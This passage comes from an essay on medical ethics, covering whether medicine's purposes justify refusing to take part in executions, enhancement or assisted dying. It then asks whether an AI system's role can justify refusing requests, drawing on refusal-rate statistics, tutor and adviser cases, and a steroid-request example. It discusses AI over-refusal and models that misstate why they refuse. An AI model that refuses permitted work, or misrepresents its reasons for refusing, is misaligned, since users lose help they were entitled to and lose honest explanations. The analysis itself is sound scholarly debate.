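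Salloch accepts that professions should regulate themselves in matters they know best, such as training and standards of treatment. But the state gives them that power because of their expertise, and knowing how to treat cancer does not make someone an expert on whether a person may end their own life. She draws on the philosopher Eric Vogelstein, who considers two ways a profession might claim moral authority. It might be especially good at discovering moral truths, but medical training does not teach that. Or it might create its own norms by agreement, but those norms are arbitrary unless there are good moral reasons for them, and people outside the profession can judge those reasons too.

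Salloch argues that what doctors may do at the end of life affects every citizen who might become terminally ill. This is her reply to the objection that the German ban regulated only doctors and left everyone else free. She also denies that lifting the ban would violate doctors' consciences, since each doctor could still refuse to assist. She finds no clear evidence that assistance would destroy trust in doctors.

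Salloch's argument may limit professional authority too much. If a government legalized torture and asked doctors to supervise it, most people would want medical associations to forbid it, even though torture is also a moral question on which doctors have no special expertise. Salloch could reply that this ban is justified by moral reasons anyone can assess, rather than by doctors' idea of themselves. But an association that opposes assisted dying could say the same about its own ban. Her argument therefore doesn't rule out such a ban, but it does require the association to defend it with reasons that outsiders can judge.

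Germany later moved toward Salloch's position. In February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a 2015 law against organized assistance with suicide, holding that people have a right to end their lives and to accept help that others freely offer. The court said that nobody has to assist, but that the rules governing doctors and pharmacists had to be consistent with that right. In May 2021 the German Medical Association's assembly removed the ban on doctors assisting with suicide from its model code.

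Letting trained practitioners other than doctors supply the drug could satisfy much of what both sides want. If only doctors can supply it, a professional ban can deny patients something the public has decided to allow. With a separate practitioner available, doctors could keep a ban for themselves without deciding the matter for everyone else.

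## Whether the purposes of medicine settled any of the three cases

Medical associations, regulators and lawmakers had to take positions on executions, enhancement and assisted dying while philosophers were still arguing about what medicine is for. The table shows how the profession answered each request. It lists three kinds of enhancement separately because doctors have treated them differently.

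| Request | Who asks | Does the person affected consent? | Does that person benefit? | Medical ends people invoke | Values from outside medicine | What the profession did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an execution | The state | Usually not | Only compared with a worse death | Against: healing, preserving life. For: sparing pain | Against: the prisoner's right to live. For: just punishment | Associations banned it; a few doctors take part |
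| Cosmetic surgery | The patient | Yes | Often, by their own standards | Against: treating disease. For: relieving distress | Against: unjust standards of beauty. For: free choice | Accepted it |
| Steroids for a healthy athlete | The athlete | Yes | Perhaps, at a risk to health | Against: treating disease, protecting health | Against: fairness in sport. For: free choice | Mostly refused; regulators can punish it |
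| Drugs to sharpen a healthy adult's mind | The patient | Yes | Slightly, if at all | Against: treating disease | For: free choice | American neurologists' academy left it to each neurologist |
| Assisted dying | The patient | Yes | Disputed | Against: healing. For: relieving suffering, a peaceful death | Against: the rule against killing. For: self-determination | Divided |

Surgeons perform millions of cosmetic operations a year, while the American Medical Association (AMA) still tells doctors not to help patients die. From medicine's goals alone, one might expect doctors to accept assisted dying more readily than anything else in the table and to be much warier of facelifts. Facelifts treat no disease, whereas patients who seek assisted dying are usually seriously ill, and both the Hastings Center and Miller and Brody count relieving the suffering of illness among medicine's goals.

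An opponent of assisted dying can answer that a facelift only fails to serve medicine's ends, whereas a lethal drug defeats them. This distinction fits the AMA's positions, since the AMA opposes both acts in the table that kill someone. But if only defeating those ends counts against an act, medicine's purposes give a much weaker reason to refuse any reasonably safe enhancement. A general moral rule against killing would explain the AMA's two positions equally well.

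The other columns don't fully explain doctors' responses either. Only executions involve a request from the state and a person who usually objects, which may be why the profession condemns them most firmly. But patients request and consent to both cosmetic surgery and steroids, so neither column explains why doctors accept one and mostly refuse the other. Outside values explain that difference better, because sports officials objected to steroids and nobody with comparable power objected to facelifts. They explain the response to executions less well, because many states allowed or required doctors to take part and the associations refused anyway.

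That refusal is the best evidence in the table that a profession's view of its purpose can make a difference. The effect is hard to isolate, though, because almost everything else also counts against an execution. A better test is Miller and Brody's case of a prisoner who consents to a lethal injection. He asks a doctor he knows for it because the state will otherwise electrocute him.

Boorse finds that hardly any of Miller and Brody's reasons for refusing this prisoner apply, because the doctor would be acting at his request, for his benefit and to give him a peaceful death. Miller and Brody also object that the injection does not respond to the prisoner's medical condition. Boorse thinks this objection is circular, since he sees no reason why an impending painful death shouldn't count as a medical condition.

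### Arras's objections to the four accounts

Arras argues that no internal morality of medicine can resolve disputes like these by itself. In his view, it either lacks the means or borrows them from outside medicine, in which case it is no longer internal.

Essentialists say medicine's norms follow from its nature. Doctors today must get a patient's informed consent, but Arras thinks nobody can derive that duty from the idea of healing, since a doctor can heal someone who never agreed to treatment. The requirement came from courts and liberal political philosophy. In the early 1970s many doctors complained that it had not grown out of medical practice, and Arras thinks they were right about that.

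Essentialists also need a way to resolve conflicts between norms. The goal of healing suggests that doctors must not kill, while the goal of relieving suffering suggests that they should help a patient die in extreme cases. Arras finds both conclusions plausible and thinks that choosing between them requires a principle from outside medicine, such as self-determination. The limits of confidentiality raise the same problem. If a psychiatrist should warn someone whom a patient has threatened to attack, the reason is that this person needs protection, and the psychiatrist could not find that reason by reflecting on healing.

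The practical precondition account explains that confidentiality matters because medicine could hardly function without it, but not how far the duty extends. Arras considers a patient with HIV who recklessly exposes sexual partners to the virus. A doctor who thinks only about keeping patients' trust will probably say nothing. Someone who values confidentiality because it protects people's control over their own lives might conclude that this patient has weakened his claim to it by disregarding his partners' control over theirs. To decide, the doctor has to weigh the patient's trust against the partners' safety, and the account doesn't explain how to do that.

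Arras criticizes historical professionalism, which gets medicine's norms from agreement among doctors, most harshly. A profession that makes its own rules can mistake its economic interests for ethics. Courts and ordinary patients tended to see the AMA's old ban on advertising as a restraint of trade, meant at least partly to protect doctors' incomes, though Arras grants that it gave some protection against sleazy self-promotion.

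Such a profession can also overlook values that matter to everyone else. In 1973 a gas explosion left Dax Cowart, a young Texan, blind and severely burned. He repeatedly asked his doctors to stop treating him, but they continued. One of them, Duane Larson, said that he had the knowledge and means to keep Cowart alive, and asked, "Why am I in medicine?" Arras reports that introductory bioethics courses now present Larson as a standard example of paternalism. His other examples include breast surgeons who refused even to discuss operations less disfiguring than a radical mastectomy, and a doctor who insisted on a clot-dissolving drug that cost about $2,000 more than its rival, even if it prevented only slightly more heart attacks.

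Larson's question shows how badly reasoning from the purpose of medicine can go wrong. But he used that reasoning to force treatment on a patient, not to refuse a request. Cowart's right to keep doctors from operating on him does not imply a right to any operation he wanted. The example therefore counts more against treating medicine's purposes as supreme than against using them as grounds for refusal.

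Arras's more general objection is that agreement among doctors cannot justify a norm to anyone else. Patients and the people who pay for health care can always ask whether the norm is right. Salloch relied on a similar point when she argued against the German ban on doctors assisting with suicide.

Arras considers Miller and Brody's evolutionary account the most plausible of the four. It can include informed consent and limits on confidentiality because it lets law and general morality influence medicine's norms. But he thinks it succeeds only by giving up internalism. Miller and Brody no longer claim that an internal morality is enough to guide a doctor, and it is hard to tell which parts of their view are internal. For example, licensing laws helped create the duty to treat contagious patients, and legal expectations have influenced what doctors mean by confidentiality.

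Assisted dying ought to be Miller and Brody's best case, because they defend it by appealing to the goals of medicine and not to a patient's right to die. Arras asks why doctors should suddenly find this argument in their own tradition after opposing the practice for centuries. He suspects the change came from outside medicine, as doctors lost authority, patients began to act as consumers, and society came to value self-determination more. He thinks these changes led Miller and Brody to give more weight to suffering and less to the rule against killing.

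Arras calls this a hunch, and it is hard to test. According to Burkett (2026), in *Does Physician-Assisted Suicide Go Far Enough?*, 72 percent of Americans favor legal assisted suicide, yet the AMA still opposes it, so public opinion does not simply determine the profession's position. The origin of an idea also does not show that it is wrong. The patients' rights movement may have drawn attention to suffering that doctors should always have taken more seriously. Even if it did, Arras would still have a good argument, because relieving suffering was a goal of medicine both before and after Miller and Brody's reinterpretation, so the goal alone cannot have determined their conclusion.

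### Veatch and Beauchamp

Robert Veatch and Tom Beauchamp published their externalist arguments in the same 2001 issue of the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* as Arras. The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe sets out several of Veatch's arguments in *The Internal Morality of Medicine: A Constructivist Approach* (2019). Veatch doubts that medicine has a single defining end, because doctors, nurses and pharmacists have somewhat different ones. Even a single oncologist may want both to prolong a patient's life and to relieve her suffering. He also denies that doctors must be the best judges of what medicine is for, since an outsider may see its ends more clearly.

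Veatch's most important argument is that medicine's ends depend on the ends of human life in general. Suppose doctors must choose between promoting health above all else and promoting it only in ways the patient accepts. The right choice depends on how much autonomy matters, which is not a medical question. Veatch would look for the answer in religion, philosophy and culture.

He applies the same reasoning to executions and concludes that if a society is right to execute criminals, it may give the task to some doctors. Ben-Moshe replies that such a society could instead authorize people in the penal system who are not doctors. That is true, but it shows only that the state doesn't need doctors to carry out executions. To show that doctors must refuse, Ben-Moshe still needs to argue that the purpose of medicine limits what they may do with their skills.

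Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, accepts that professional roles carry real obligations. His main objection to the authority of professional standards is that they can be incomplete, incoherent or morally unacceptable. He gives the example of social science in the late 1960s, when several cases of researchers abusing human subjects caused controversy. At about the same time, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman published a book on values in research, and social scientists realized they had no adequate standards for practices such as deceiving the people they studied. But Kelman belonged to the field he was criticizing, so the example does not show that only outsiders can correct a profession.

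Miller and Brody say that doctors should reconsider medical morality from time to time, and that society's values will inevitably influence them when they do. Beauchamp agrees but thinks this is "fatal to internalism", because it implies that some of the profession's own standards may be expendable and that some outside standards are essential.

Externalists have to explain why doctors have duties that other people lack. They usually answer that general norms become more specific when people apply them to medicine. Everyone should avoid harming others, for instance, and for a surgeon this includes sterilizing the instruments. Barker and colleagues quote Beauchamp, who calls this "narrowing the scope of the norms".

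Beauchamp also admits a difficulty for externalists. If medicine cannot settle its own disputes, something else must, but philosophers have no agreed moral theory to offer. He thinks their theories are more contested than the ordinary morality they are meant to explain. An externalist can tell two doctors who disagree about assisted dying that their disagreement is about killing and self-determination. This helps them see what to argue about, but not who is right.

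### Replies from Pellegrino and from Miller and Brody

Pellegrino (2005), in *The "Telos" of Medicine and the Good of the Patient*, holds that medicine's purpose lies in the nature of the activity and does not depend on what anyone wants from it. Medicine exists because people fall ill and need help. Pellegrino feared that if society could choose medicine's purposes, it could use doctors for anything. Ben-Moshe thinks this overlooks the possibility that medicine's norms come from a morality that applies to every society. A universal rule against torture, for example, would forbid a government to use doctors as torturers even if its citizens approved.

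Pellegrino can also answer Arras's objection about informed consent. He ranks the four parts of the patient's good, placing the patient's own view of what is good above the medical good, and the spiritual good above everything else. A blood transfusion might help a Jehovah's Witness physically, but Pellegrino says it could never heal the patient, because it would violate the patient's highest good. Ignoring patients' choices also violates their dignity, so he concludes that respect for autonomy does follow from the end of medicine.

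Pellegrino gets this result by including much more in medicine's end than health. As he says, lawyers, teachers and clergy must also respect human dignity and spiritual beliefs. An externalist could accept nearly all of this and add that such values come from general morality. The ranking also makes it harder for Pellegrino to oppose assisted dying. Suppose a patient sincerely believes that her spiritual good permits her to choose death. To tell her she is mistaken, he has to appeal not just to the purpose of medicine but also to natural law, which he thinks binds everyone.

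Miller and Brody claim less for their internal morality than Pellegrino does for his. In their 1998 article on managed care, they answer the charges that an internal morality adds nothing to ethical analysis, that it merely defends doctors' traditional power, and that medicine has no single core morality. Their work on assisted dying suggests that they think it adds norms for how doctors practice. They argue there that respect for autonomy and the relief of suffering leave out these norms, and so cannot by themselves justify a doctor's help. By 2001, as Boorse notes, they had made clear that a doctor may violate the internal morality when moral considerations from outside medicine outweigh it.

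On this view, medicine's ends and duties are one consideration among several, which is consistent with Arras's view that they cannot guide a doctor alone. They can still be useful. The duty of competence, for example, gave Miller and Brody a clear reason to require good palliative care before a doctor helps a patient die. An externalist could reach the same requirement from a general duty to try gentler measures before an irreversible one. If so, the internal morality is a convenient statement of what doctors owe patients, but not a separate source of authority.

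### Work since 2015

Boorse's *Goals of Medicine* (2016) challenges the belief that medical tradition limits doctors to fighting disease or promoting health. He argues that Hippocratic doctors provided contraception for reasons unrelated to health. Even if the tradition is dated only from the nineteenth century, doctors were by then giving women anesthesia during childbirth, although the pain of normal labor is not a disease. Boorse also objects to Miller, Brody and Chung's claim that doctors need to relieve only suffering that comes from a malady. They do not count pregnancy as a malady, so he thinks their rule would exclude pain relief in labor.

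His history also weakens the appeal to the Hippocratic Oath. He cites scholars who believe that classical Greek doctors did not know the oath, and he concludes that it was probably untypical of Hippocratic medicine. If the oath is set aside, he says, assisted suicide becomes another ancient medical service that did not aim at health. This seriously undermines any case against assisted dying that relies on an unbroken tradition. An essentialist is less vulnerable, because doctors may have misunderstood medicine's purpose from the beginning.

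An essentialist can also say that doctors may do some things other than fight disease, but have a special reason not to cause disease or injury. *Conscientious Objection or an Internal Morality of Medicine?* argues along these lines that a doctor who refuses to perform euthanasia is being loyal to medicine, not imposing private beliefs on patients. It applies the same reasoning to abortion and contraception, both of which it says cause a pathology. But few people would conclude that every doctor should refuse to prescribe contraceptives. The argument supports letting individual doctors refuse better than it supports having the profession forbid these acts.

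Other recent work defends a distinctive medical ethics without relying on a fixed essence. Rhodes (2019) argues that medical ethics differs from the ethics of everyday life and cannot be derived from it. She criticizes, among other views, the four principles that Beauchamp developed with James Childress. Ben-Moshe proposes that doctors, patients and other professionals, such as lawyers and philosophers, should work out medicine's norms together, starting from the goal of "benefitting patients in need of prima facie medical treatment and care". Doctors' judgments could carry extra weight, but the norms would be correct only if everyone relevant took part, had the necessary knowledge and agreed freely.

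Under this proposal, outsiders would help to make the norms, which answers Arras's complaint that doctors cannot justify a norm to outsiders just by agreeing on it. Ben-Moshe also thinks the proposal would produce duties that general moral theories might miss. He describes a doctor who treats both a man with HIV and the man's wife, who doesn't know about the infection. A general theory might require the doctor to tell her, but Ben-Moshe suggests that the doctor's special duty of confidentiality could come first. Arras used a very similar case to show that medicine needs outside help. An externalist could also defend silence on general grounds, by arguing that people will avoid HIV tests if they expect doctors to tell their partners.

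The end Ben-Moshe gives medicine is broad enough to cover both prolonging life and relieving suffering, so it does not settle whether a doctor may help someone die. He says it rules out taking part in executions because they do not benefit patients, but the prisoner who fears the electric chair could claim to benefit. On requests to amputate a healthy limb, Ben-Moshe would have the participants compare similar procedures and decide whether amputation counts as medical care. This is sensible, but the answer would depend on the participants' reasons at least as much as on the end of medicine.

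The debate over whether medicine has a purpose has continued. Schramme (2017), in a handbook chapter on the goals of medicine, concluded that these goals will probably remain contested and cannot directly settle how people should use medicine. BioEdge's *Does medicine have a telos?* describes an issue of the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* whose contributors tried to explain health and disease without mentioning medicine's goals.

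### Arras's modest alternative

Arras would keep an internal morality of medicine but expect much less of it. He gives only a rough sketch of what it might contain:

- duties that make medical practice possible, such as confidentiality;
- traditional maxims such as "do no harm", which work as rules of thumb and imply that doctors should not sacrifice their patients' interests to society's;
- a strict duty to put patients' welfare ahead of the doctor's income and other interests, because patients are vulnerable and know less.

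These norms would give doctors an identity as professionals, not just as people selling a service. They would also teach new doctors some of the virtues they need, including courage, compassion and truthfulness. Arras does not expect these norms to resolve hard cases.

The purposes of medicine can still give a doctor a starting point. A prison doctor would begin from the duty not to sacrifice the prisoner to the state, so anyone who wanted the doctor to give a lethal injection would have to justify an exception. For a cosmetic surgeon, the duty to put patients before income would count against misleading advertisements, but not against every operation. "Do no harm" would make a doctor hesitate before helping a patient die, but it wouldn't show whether death would harm that patient.

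Most of this also applies outside medicine. Boorse points out that anyone whom clients trust to act in their interest must refuse a request that is sure to harm them. A financial adviser should turn down an order for a terrible investment, just as a surgeon should refuse to amputate two healthy legs.

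## Whether an AI system's role can give it grounds to refuse

Companies now offer AI systems as tutors, financial advisers, medical assistants and companions. Most of these run on large language models, which learn from text how to respond to requests in ordinary language. If a human financial adviser should refuse a client's order for a terrible investment, it seems that software doing the same job should too. But the adviser's reason to refuse comes from a role whose purpose clients, employers and regulators all recognize, and it is less clear that software has such a role.

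### Standards for a role instead of preferences

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, which they usually treat as preferences to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a mistake. People's preferences change, sometimes because an addictive or oppressive environment has shaped them, and there are some preferences that nobody should help to satisfy. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road even if its passenger is in a hurry.

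*Execution, Enhancement and Assisted Dying* argues that developers already train AI systems to meet something like a role's standards, though they don't describe it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the kind they rate higher. Developers call this learning human preferences. But the raters usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so their ratings measure how well an answer meets a standard, not what the raters want for themselves.

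Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant, which has no specific task, should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user values. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets the user's values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone and might refuse a request to harm others directly.

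That last example is the only refusal on the list, and it has little to do with the role of assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves compare this limit to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which applies to everyone. A taxi driver or a hairdresser should also refuse to help hurt someone. The ideal of a good assistant is therefore more useful for deciding how to help people than for deciding when to refuse them.

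### What a tutor should turn down

Narrower roles give more guidance. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) study relational norms, the expectations that go with particular types of relationship. They sort these norms by four functions a relationship can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. A teacher's relationship with a student, for example, combines care with hierarchy.

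In one of their examples, a lonely and depressed user tells a chatbot that they have nobody to talk to. The chatbot declines to discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This reply could be a sensible limit for a math tutor, but it would look like a malfunction in a wellness app that screens for mental health problems.

The AI tutor's role justifies turning the user away, but this refusal is much weaker than a doctor's refusal to execute a prisoner. It implies only that the user has come to the wrong place, and the tutor's developer presumably hopes that someone else will talk to the user.

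A role gives stronger grounds for refusing a request that would defeat the role's purpose. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a study of whether models keep to their assigned roles under pressure from users, includes a case in which a student brings a calculus problem to an AI tutor minutes before a quiz deadline. The tutor offers to walk through the problem and then solves it. The study's judge rated this a clear breach of academic integrity, because the reply looked like tutoring but did the student's work. The same answer from a calculator would not be a breach, because nobody expects a calculator to teach. In another case, a model acting as a financial adviser gave tailored retirement advice without discussing how much risk the client could tolerate, which Miller and Brody would call a failure of competence.

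*Springdrift* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents over long periods, compares an AI professional to a guide dog. A guide dog refuses to step into traffic that its handler can't see, and the handler relies on it to refuse. The comparison suits the tutor, because the student presumably signed up to learn calculus. It fits another of *Springdrift*'s examples less well, an AI accountant that refuses to file a fraudulent document. The refusal gives a client who wants to commit fraud nothing he wanted, so its justification must come from the law and from what accountants owe to other people.

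Even the tutor's refusal overrides what the student wants at that moment. Earp and colleagues ask whether an AI tutor, therapist or caregiver should ever do this for a user's own good. They suggest competent users could agree to it in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A student could tell the tutor in September to withhold full solutions in December, even if she begs for them.

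### Professional and general ethics inside one model

A single language model may do the work of a tutor, a lawyer, a doctor and a translator. Asscher and Musolesi (2026) argue in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* that this creates conflicts that most AI guidelines overlook. The guidelines list general values such as fairness and avoiding harm, which are too broad to determine how faithfully a model should translate a misogynistic text. Translators, lawyers and doctors have more specific norms. Models probably learn these from professional codes, online discussions and examples of professional work, and developers adjust the result through further training.

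Asscher and Musolesi describe three ways to settle conflicts between professional norms and general ethics. The model could always follow general ethics, always follow professional ethics, or strike a balance that depends on the situation. They call this balance an equilibrium, borrowing the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls.

To find out where a model's equilibrium lies, a researcher has to give it a series of nearly identical cases, because a single case would not show how it differs from other models. Suppose a client tells a model acting as a legal adviser, in confidence, about a threat to someone else. The cases range from a vague threat that depends on what other people do to an imminent one. A model that breaks the client's confidence only when the threat is imminent gives more weight to professional ethics than one that also breaks it in milder cases.

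Asscher and Musolesi also explain how a developer could move this threshold, by retraining the model to maximize a total reward:

R_total = α · R_prof − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R_prof scores how well the model follows the professional norm that the developer wants, such as breaking confidence at a lower level of threat. D_KL measures how far the retrained model's behavior, π, has moved from the existing model's, π_ref. The weights α and β set the trade-off between the two. If β is large, the model changes only slightly, which protects the rest of its behavior but may leave the threshold for breaking confidence close to where it was.

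The developer decides where the threshold should be by choosing R_prof, since the formula does not determine it. A developer could use the same method to make the model keep secrets for longer. Asscher and Musolesi accept that the choice of R_prof is partly subjective. Their method could show which norms a model follows, but someone still has to judge those norms by outside values, much as Arras argued about the internal morality of medicine.

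### Purposes that a company can rewrite

A developer can change both an AI system's purpose and its thresholds with a single update, whereas no medical association could change how every doctor treats patients all at once. Earp and colleagues describe an update after which the AI companion Replika stopped reciprocating users' sexual advances. Some users reported that the change harmed them.

Doctors also work under the influence of third parties. Earp and colleagues mention insurers, whose interests may differ from those of both doctor and patient. An insurer that wants a doctor to act against a patient has to persuade or pressure the doctor, who can refuse, whereas a developer can retrain a model that refuses. If the purposes of an AI system's role are to limit what its developer may ask of it, something must limit the developer's power to change those purposes.

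Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, looks for that limit in the developer's own duties. A fiduciary is someone who has discretion over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange points out that a developer, unlike a doctor or teacher, can unilaterally set and revise the terms of the relationship. He argues that a developer becomes a fiduciary by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites the user to rely on it, even if the terms of service deny it. The developer then owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candor. Training an assistant to keep people engaged could conflict with the duty of loyalty even if no user was harmed.

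On this view, a company that sells a tutor has invited students to rely on it to teach them, and can't quietly turn it into a tool that does their homework. The company could still make the change openly, by renaming the product and telling its users. Lange's duties would govern how it made the change, but not oblige anyone to keep offering a tutor. They also don't necessarily cover models that people download and run on their own computers, where the user may set the purpose.

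Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone an AI system affects to have a say in its purpose by negotiating its standards. Copyright holders, for example, could veto a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Where negotiation is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept standards that people would agree to if they did negotiate. This only weakly constrains a company that judges for itself what people would agree to, since it doesn't have to ask anyone.

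### No license, no peers and no shared history

A doctor who violates professional norms can lose the license to practice, partly on the judgment of other doctors, but a language model has no license and no colleagues to judge it. Doctors have also had centuries to argue about their norms, while AI tutors have been in wide use for only a few years.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It proposes that developers design conversational agents as digital fiduciaries, with duties based partly on a doctor's duty to a patient. Professionals who breach such duties may have to pay substantial penalties. An AI model has no money, so a court would have to make a company pay, which could still deter bad conduct because the company controls the model.

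Outside testers could do some of what peers do. *Springdrift* proposes that AI professionals refuse only for reasons they can state, and that their refusals be subject to audit. But an auditor needs a standard. Asscher and Musolesi leave the choice of standard to whoever does the evaluation, whereas a medical board can start from a code that doctors have debated in public.

A model trained on medical codes and textbooks has learned some of medicine's history, including its disagreements, but it doesn't hold a position in the profession. This matters on the philosopher Michael Hardimon's account, in which role obligations attach to positions in a social structure but also depend partly on whether people accept those positions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies his account to the people for whom AI agents act. For example, if an academic supervises students and also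 owes work to a funder, an agent acting for her could infer from those roles that a student's urgent problem and the funder's deadline both matter, before she gave it any instructions.

This suggests that an AI system may not need its own profession if it works for someone who has one. Software that drafts prescriptions for a hospital's doctors can follow the same professional limits they do, and a doctor with a license and colleagues is responsible for what it produces. A health app that advises the public with no professional in charge has no such limits to follow and no doctor responsible for its advice.

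### One refusal repeated to millions of users

A patient refused by one doctor can often try another, but a developer's decision about what its model should refuse can affect millions of people at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) study the more extreme case where everyone relies on the same algorithm. They concentrate on hiring and find the fear of exclusion exaggerated. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate goes without a job whether or not the firms rank people the same way.

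This reassurance doesn't apply to AI assistants, because their help, unlike jobs, is not scarce. Turning one user away doesn't create a place for another, so a rule that every assistant followed could exclude the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan's example of film awards is closer to this case, since every jury could choose the same actor. They expect competition to reduce this effect, because viewers would lose interest in an awards show that copied the others. An AI company could similarly attract users by granting what its rivals refuse. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future research.

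Current models differ in what they refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The strictest complied, at least partly, with 8 percent and the most permissive with 38 percent. However, Jo (2026) notes in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that separately trained models often give strikingly similar answers. Jo shows that whether they agree too much depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. A user who tries another assistant may therefore get a different answer, but it is hard to say how often.

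If a professional refusal is correct, every member of the profession should refuse, so uniformity is desirable. But scale makes mistakes more harmful, and uniformity can make them harder to discover. A mathematical result by Hedden and Raghavan helps explain why. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option happens to fail a few times early on, people who share one record may abandon it for good. If they split into groups that keep separate records, at least one group is more likely to keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, separate groups make society less likely to be mistaken about which option is better.

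Similarly, because the Netherlands and Oregon allowed assisted dying while other places did not, both sides can now argue from records of what followed. If every AI system refused a borderline request, there would be no such record. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared system can avoid much of this problem if it experiments a little. Such experiments are easier to accept for film recommendations than for drug doses.

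### Whose refusal it is

When a model refuses, it may be unclear whether the judgment is its own or its maker's. Li and colleagues sorted refusals by the reason given. In 70 percent, the model appealed to ethics or the law; in 23 percent, it gave no reason; in 6 percent, it cited rules or policies governing it; and in 1 percent, it claimed to be unable to help. Most refusals therefore read as if the model had judged the request for itself, but one can't tell from their wording where the judgment came from. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as reflecting values that developers programmed into a system or that the system learned.

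*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) distinguishes a safety filter that blocks harmful requests from an AI system that declines to take part in research because of preferences about itself. It requires evidence of those preferences before a refusal counts as the system's own. A conscientious refusal would need comparable evidence, because it rests on a person's core moral beliefs and people disagree about whether AI systems have such beliefs.

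A professional refusal doesn't need such evidence. Software that refused to record "ears normal" without an examination would be applying the same norm as a careful doctor, even if it had no convictions. The argument from roles therefore avoids the question of what, if anything, a model believes, which is the best reason to think it can apply to AI systems.

Someone must still be responsible when an AI system refuses a request. Earp and colleagues note that a person who disobeys an order can take responsibility for doing so, and that AI systems may lack this ability. If a hospital or a developer chose the norm behind the refusal, one of them should be responsible for it, and users should be able to find out which. Lange's duty of candor seems to require at least that much. A model misleads its user if it calls a request unethical when the developer excluded the subject for commercial reasons.

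### Three assistants and a sprinter

Suppose a healthy adult sprinter asks three AI systems to plan a twelve-week course of anabolic steroids, including the drug, the dose and where to get it. The first is a general assistant. The second is a hospital system that drafts prescriptions for doctors to approve. The third is a coaching app advertised as making athletes faster.

| | General assistant | Hospital's assistant | Coaching app |
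|---|---|---|---|
| Role end | Helping users with their own aims | Preventing and treating illness | Improving athletic performance |
| Would steroids serve it? | Yes, if speed is the user's aim | No, and they could damage his health | Yes, unless the end includes fair competition |
| Main grounds for refusing | Law, harm, fairness | Role end, law, harm | Law, harm, fairness |
| If the drug were harmless, legal and permitted in sport | Help | Probably send him elsewhere | Help |

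Only the hospital's assistant can refuse based on the purpose of its role alone. The requested drug would treat no illness and could cause one. The same purpose would also give the assistant a reason to refuse if the hospital's managers told it to recommend testosterone to every tired man because the hospital profits from it. The managers could rewrite the assistant's instructions, but the doctors who approve its prescriptions would still have their own duties to patients. If the requested drug were harmless, the assistant's role would give it a much weaker reason to refuse, similar to the math tutor's reason for not discussing loneliness.

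The coaching app's purpose supports the request, because steroids improve performance. Its developer could define the purpose as improving performance within the rules of the sport, and many human coaches would say that coaching has always included this. But if fairness is part of the app's purpose only because the developer added a phrase, the justification for refusing is whatever made the phrase worth adding. The World Anti-Doping Code bars coaches as well as doctors from supplying banned drugs. The Code may not apply to an app's developer, but a sprinter who followed the app's advice could still fail a drug test.

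The general assistant's role includes respect for the sprinter's autonomy, which favors explaining what the drugs do and letting him decide, and respect for other people, which counts against helping him cheat them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can follow their own aims with their own AI systems when this puts little burden on others, but his doping would put some on his competitors. If he never raced and only wanted bigger muscles, the objection about fairness would disappear. The remaining objections would be the harm to himself and the law, which depends on where he lives. Anabolic steroids are controlled drugs in both the United States and Britain, but British law lets adults possess them for personal use.

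A general safety policy can settle the request without considering roles. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters for language models, includes a policy that lets a system explain what a controlled substance contains and what its effects are, but forbids it to encourage or help anyone to use one. Under this policy, all three assistants could describe the dangers of steroids, but none could write the sprinter a dosing plan. Models may not apply such rules consistently. In Li and colleagues' study, models declined 95 percent of requests about violent crime but only 47 percent of requests for specialized advice, a category that includes medical questions.

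Suppose the sprinter is already taking steroids and asks which blood tests would show liver damage. The hospital's assistant should answer, for the same reason that a doctor may monitor such an athlete's heart. The coaching app should send him to a doctor, since it isn't competent to interpret the results. The general assistant can explain the tests and also urge him to see a doctor. A filter that applied the policy strictly might block all three answers as help with using a controlled substance, even though the hospital's assistant is meant to protect patients' health.

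## How AI systems and their makers handle comparable requests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each written a document on how their AI models should behave, including when they should refuse. These documents resemble a medical association's code of ethics, but each company can change its own without asking anyone else.

### What developers want their models to refuse

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models and plays a large part in training them. Of the three documents, it comes closest to an argument from roles. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for the ways it differs from a human being. The company doesn't want standards to fall as AI systems take over work that conscientious people used to do. Like the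 ideal assistant of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the example of this professional helps more in deciding how to do a job than in deciding which jobs to refuse.

Anthropic mostly explains refusals by appealing to harm. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The contractor's reason has little to do with the purpose of building. The contractor would refuse to build a balcony without a railing because someone could fall off and the code forbids it, even though it would still be a balcony.

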